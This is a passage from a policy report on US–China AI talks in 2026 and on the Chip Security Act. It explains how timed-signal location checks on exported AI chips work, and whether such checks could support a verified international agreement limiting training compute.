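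Trump made the other claim to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi thought it was good "to have at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". This was friendlier to guardrails than his September post. On the same day, though, he said he opposed strong regulations to control AI and would not allow them.

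China's account confirms neither claim. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His statement is consistent with what Bessent described, but it does not mention military decisions, and Xi had used almost the same words in September. A longer Korean-language account, Xinhua's *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), adds only that Trump wanted more cooperation on agriculture, energy and superintelligence. Beijing may have agreed in private to everything Bessent described, but the Shenzhen understanding is not even a joint statement, because that would require both governments to announce the position.

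It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and Xinhua's accounts of the summit do not mention a session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count the leaders' conversation as the November dialogue.

### The five steps compared

The table applies the three-part test for a verified agreement to each step.

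| Step | Obligation | Means of checking | Consequence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None | None | None |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Keep humans in control of nuclear use (political, with no legal force) | None | None |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Start a dialogue, by China's account | Each side can see whether talks happen | None |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Hold another exchange in or by November and set up an incident channel (political) | Each side can see whether these exist, but cannot detect a warning that the other withholds | None |
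| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account; "minimum guardrails" undefined | None | None |

Each side can check only the other's promises to meet or to open a line of communication. Neither government has promised the other anything about which models its companies build, how they test them, or how many chips they use.

### Are the talks worth having?

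Supporters argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before something goes wrong. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into a power company in the other, the intrusion would look exactly like an attack to the victims, and their government might have only hours to decide how to respond. A call to explain would help only if the people who took it believed it, which is more likely if they have dealt with the callers before and found them honest. EconoTimes describes an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche points to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. But he also argues that the United States and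 China still lack shared criteria for when to send a warning and how to respond to one.

Singer wants narrow, more technical talks about how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He thinks such talks could work better than they did in 2024 because Chinese researchers now take the risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said its results were similar to his company's. Singer would still keep some things secret, such as the methods developers use to make a model reveal sensitive data.

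Sceptics have some reason to doubt that Beijing would keep its side of a bargain. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon requested a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined. A working line is of little use if one side will not answer when relations are bad. A government could also use an incident channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

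The other worry is that Beijing will use the talks to loosen export controls. Singer supports talks but shares this worry. He thinks Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. The United States would have no way to check those promises, so China could quietly drop them after receiving chips that Washington could not easily get back.

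So far the AI talks have not loosened any controls. Greer kept chips out of the September meeting, and the United States tightened its rules just before the Shenzhen summit, which still took place. But the sceptics are right that diplomacy with Beijing affects the controls. Trump approved H200 sales after a summit with Xi, and his administration delayed new blacklistings to avoid raising tensions. In both cases the pressure came from the wider relationship, so cancelling the AI dialogue would not remove it.

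The case for a narrow channel seems stronger than the case against it. Neither side would give up much by having one, and Washington can investigate a warning from Beijing without having to trust it. The doubts about compliance matter much more for promises that would require a government to give up a lot, and neither government has made any of those yet. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the channel more useful there by naming the office on each side that will answer it, agreeing on a few examples of what must go through it, and running a test call.

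## What would the chip location bills require, and could they support an agreement?

Export rules only work if chips stay where sellers send them, and some don't. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers. The co-founder is accused of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The servers were worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October. Vietnam Star also reports investigations into alleged smuggling rings that moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China.

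Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips, since successful smuggling leaves no customs record. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

The AI Action Plan suggested exploring ways to confirm where chips are. The Chip Security Act would turn that suggestion into a legal requirement.

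### What the Chip Security Act requires

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* in the House in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Location verification means any method of confirming where an exported chip is.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) compares the two versions in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. In June, Huizenga offered a third version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House's annual defence bill.

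| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checks due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What counts as a check | Location verification on the chip | Audits, company attestations, timed signals or others | The same |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a check fails | Commerce may require one |
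| Study of stronger features | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| After the study | Commerce must require the features it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

All three cover roughly the chips that already need a licence for China, and computers that contain them. The June text leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so a gaming card would not need a check.

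Under the later texts, Commerce could accept alternatives to timed signals. These include periodic audits at the buyer's data centre, a statement from an American-headquartered company that it controls its chips and can account for all of them, or anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

The June text also lets Commerce vary the requirements by region and company. This is sensible, because a Microsoft data centre in Ireland needs less monitoring than a new cloud company in Johor, but the flexibility would also let a reluctant department do very little. The March text called for reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text calls only for checks consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would send to Congress. Commerce could also waive the requirements on 30 days' notice, but only if it showed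 with figures that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left it unable to deal with foreign chips by other means. By some accounts, the current commerce secretary has already stalled several curbs on chip sales.

If Trump signed the June text in December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommendations by July 2027, then issue a draft rule by September and a final rule by December. The study of stronger features would come a year later, and exporters might not have to adopt them until December 2030. Nvidia will probably have replaced its main data-centre chip several times by then.

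Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because a data centre that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at very short notice for this reason. Rehman has no legal training and did not research the bill deeply, but the point seems right. A company that had resold its chips could borrow others for the day, unless the auditors checked that each chip was one Nvidia had sold it.

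### How does a timed signal work?

*Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), a law review note, describes three main ways to locate a chip remotely. The chip can report its own position, an observer can infer it from the chip's network connections, or a server can time how long the chip takes to answer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the first two are easy to fake. Timing is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light.

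ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper co-written by a company that sells location checks, describes the basic components. A check would run like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, which sits in an isolated part of its hardware. Each chip has its own key.
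3. The server receives the answer, stops the clock and checks the signature. It now knows which chip answered and how long the answer took.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to go both ways, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Even a perfectly straight radio link, in which signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, would only cut this to about 17.

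Delays from indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip takes to sign its reply can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, so the server should repeat the test before anyone accuses the owner of smuggling.

The accuracy needed depends on how close the chip is to China. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in China. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was not in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that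 the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That would be enough for Hanoi if the chip had a good connection to a nearby server.

A smuggler can also block the signal. The June text does not require a feature that would disable the chip, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would keep working without responding to checks. BIS would get, at most, a list of chips that had stopped responding, some of them because they were broken or switched off. The list would still be useful. If all 5,000 chips in a data centre had failed to respond for a month, BIS could ask the operator to explain and could refuse its next order. The checks would probably do most to deter middlemen who hope to buy again.

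A timed signal does not show what the chip is computing or for whom. If a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Johor, the chip will pass every location check. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to cover such cases.

### Objections from industry and Beijing

Industry opponents of the bill have called its requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia seems to have been less worried in private. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that the company had told Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who backs the bill, that chip tracking was technically doable.

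Nvidia more or less confirmed this on 30 November, when it said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are. It also announced a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

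So location checks seem possible, but it is less clear how well they work against someone trying to defeat them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law calls the technology untested at scale and says timing is often unreliable for pinpointing a chip. Experience with 100,000 chips partly addresses these concerns, but presumably most of their owners had no reason to cheat. Nvidia has also not given a start date for the new requirement.

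The other objection is about security. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", since hackers could use them too, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. This slightly overstates the June text, under which the act cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or a location check that needs hardware changes. The clause does not ban kill switches, and it preserves the department's other enforcement powers. But the supporters are right on the main point, that a chip can answer a timed signal without having a kill switch.

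Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* responds to the privacy concern by noting that a timed signal can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. That is true of the signal, but the owner also has to trust the software that sends it, which comes from an American company subject to American law. Beijing's suspicion isn't obviously unreasonable, and Washington would be very unlikely to allow Huawei to run equivalent software in American data centres.

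The June text covers chips exported to any foreign country, so it could also apply to H200s that China buys legally. Beijing has been holding back most of those chips, and a tracking requirement would give it another reason to do so.

### Where the bills stand

The Chip Security Act is moving through Congress with two other measures. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced chips, such as the H200, would not reduce American supply, break existing controls on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence, a process Lawfare compares to congressional oversight of arms sales. The MATCH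 Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment within 150 days.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. In July, senators prepared to attach all three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected at once (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

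Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on 3 December. Politico called this his first sign of support, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the package needed and that Bloomberg expected the text of the defence bill within days.

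As of 5 December, none of this was law. Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and Trump had to sign it. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the same annual bill. If the final text follows the June amendment, Commerce could finish its rule without requiring anyone to report chips that fail the check.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would also prevent Trump from offering Xi Blackwell chips in exchange for anything until about mid-2028, unless the final text lets the president waive the ban. People who fear a "chips for safety" deal would see that as an advantage, but it would also leave American negotiators with less to offer.

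### Could location checks support a verified agreement?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training any model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold that the Biden administration used to identify the most capable models. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. A developer with 100,000 H200s would reach the limit in a little under ten months. During that time, location checks would correctly show every chip in its declared data centre, just as they would if the chips were answering customers' questions instead.

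The Chip Security Act would not cover most of the chips that such an agreement would need to include. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, which China would most want to check. It also would not cover Huawei's chips in China, the ones Washington knows least about.

The results would also go only to the US, since exporters would report to BIS. This is easier to fix, because anyone with a server and a way to check the chip's signature can time its response. Chinese officials could use their own servers to time responses from chips in the US, and American officials could do the same for chips in China, so neither side would have to trust the other's clock.

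Each government would have to trust the other's chipmakers, though. When BIS looks for smugglers, it can assume that Nvidia is honest and gave each chip its own key. In an agreement between governments, the cheater might be a government with influence over the chipmaker. Huawei could put the same key in two chips, leave one in a declared data centre to answer signals, and use the other at a secret site. To rule this out, inspectors would need to count chips as they left the factory, or look for hidden data centres by other means. Large ones are hard to hide, since 100,000 H200s would draw at least 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

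Researchers have proposed much more than location checks for verifying an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways of checking, so that anyone who defeats one would still have to get past the others. They include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs. Inspectors would track chips and verify what they were doing.

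Inspectors could check samples of the work done on the chips. A device beside the chips would keep a tamper-proof fingerprint of the data passing through them, and the developer would declare what work the chips had done. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen pieces of that work on a computer both sides trusted and see whether the fingerprints matched. If a developer had lied about 1% of the pieces, a random check of 300 would catch at least one lie about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The developer would not have to hand the model to a foreign government, but someone would have to build a computer that both governments trusted with it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools they describe do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them.

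Congress seems to have moved away from checking what a chip is computing. The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" for doing this. The June 2026 text does not mention them, although Commerce could still study them under a general clause on unauthorised use.

Every version of the bill allows Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which could help with an agreement fairly soon. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. This seems right, because a limit on computing power has to start from a count of existing chips, and recording chips as companies sell them is much easier than finding them all years later. China would need to keep a similar record of Huawei's chips and let someone check it.

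A narrower deal might work with roughly the technology in the bill. Washington could license a fixed number of H200s to named civilian data centres in China, and Beijing could agree to timed signals and short-notice audits there. The signals would show if chips left the area, and the audits would catch shorter moves, such as to a military laboratory across town. Washington could stop deliveries if Beijing refused an audit. But Beijing would have to accept American tracking software and inspectors in exchange for chips that it has mostly been turning away.
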